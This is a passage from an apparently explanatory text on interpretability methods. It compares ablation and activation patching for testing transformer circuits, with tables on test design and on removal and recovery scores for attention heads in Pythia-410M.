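The paper compares seven well-known studies and finds that no two made all six choices the same way. In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating individual connections would be a stricter test, because ablating whole heads keeps all connections between heads in the circuit, including any that the description leaves out.

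The last two choices give four different tests:

| Starting prompt | Intervention | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit's clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The behaviour continues |
| Corrupted | Restore everything outside the circuit | The behaviour stays absent |

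The second and third tests both check whether the circuit can produce the behaviour, but the third is more demanding. In the second, the researcher restores the circuit in a corrupted run, and clean information can leave the circuit and reach the output through connections the circuit doesn't include. In the third, the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, so information about the clean prompt has to go through the circuit.

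The paper concludes that the ablation determines which task the circuit has to perform. Gao and colleagues' Python example fits this view. Patching between prompts that share a variable name only requires the circuit to carry the variable's type, while mean ablation over general code also requires it to find the variable. Both tests are reasonable, and they should return different circuits.

But two ablation methods can also produce different circuits because one method's replacement value causes more of the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. Researchers have to rule this out before concluding that the task changed.

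### Testing the same heads by removal and recovery

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, applied ablation and patching to the same sets of heads in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads. Their prompts contain long runs of symbols, such as 50 Bs and 150 Cs, and end by asking for either "various" or "successful", though neither answer is correct. Swapping the numbers of Bs and Cs changes the logit difference between the two words. Li and colleagues called this change the count effect and looked for the heads responsible for it.

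They tested each set of heads at the last token in two ways:

- removal = 1 − |count effect after zeroing the heads| / |original count effect|
- recovery = 1 − |original count effect − change caused by patching| / |original count effect|

To measure recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with their average outputs on prompts with the opposite counts. They did this in both directions and averaged the two scores. A score of 1 means that zeroing the heads eliminated the count effect or, for recovery, that patching them reproduced it exactly. Patching that overshoots the effect lowers the recovery score.

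The search added heads one at a time, weighting the two scores equally. The table compares the heads it selected with the same number selected by a simpler rule, labelled "sensitivity-only".

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal, joint search | Recovery, joint search | Removal, sensitivity-only | Recovery, sensitivity-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 0.920 | 0.960 |
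| Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 0.704 | 0.648 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.831 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 0.895 | 0.716 |

The heads found by the simpler rule always did better on removal and worse on recovery. With random order, for example, zeroing them removed nearly 90% of the count effect, but patching them reproduced it less well. Zeroing heads can remove the effect by disrupting the model, without moving its output towards the answer for the opposite counts. The effect can also be reproduced by patching heads that the model doesn't need to maintain it, as in the two-component example.

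The joint search's removal and recovery scores differ by at most about 0.1, and the two patching directions gave results within about 0.05 of each other. But the search chose heads that did well on both removal and recovery, so we can't infer how often the two tests agree for other heads. Recovery also leaves the rest of the model running, so it doesn't show that the heads could produce the count effect alone.

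Ablation was also useful for testing whether heads found with artificial prompts matter in ordinary language. Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. Zeroing eight heads chosen using only symbol prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points.

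### Choosing a method for the question

Activation patching between matched prompts, in both directions, is the right starting point for finding what makes the model choose one answer over another.

To find what a behaviour needs, a researcher can ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and check that the behaviour continues. The replacement values should contain none of the information the circuit is supposed to handle, which for the Python task includes the variable's name and type. Ablating only the circuit then shows whether the intact model depends on it. If the behaviour survives, ablating the main components and then rescoring the others may reveal backups.

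Neither experiment shows whether a component is specific to the behaviour. For that, the researcher has to ablate it on unrelated tasks too, as Li and Subramani did with whole circuits. The combination of results suggests what the component does:

| Patching between matched prompts | Ablation on this task | Ablation on unrelated tasks | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Low | Carries the difference between the answers, mainly for this task |
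| High | High | High | Carries information that many tasks use, such as the important words in a prompt |
| Near zero | High | High | Does low-level work shared by many tasks |
| Near zero | High | Low | Supports this behaviour in the same way for both answers |
| High | Low | Low | Carries the difference, but other components can do without it |
| Low | Low until other components are removed | Low | Acts as a backup |

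These are hypotheses to check, because a high score from either method can also come from a replacement that disrupts later layers. Researchers can check the components that matter most to an explanation by repeating the ablation with a different replacement value, such as Li and Janson's optimal constant, and the patching with a different matched prompt.
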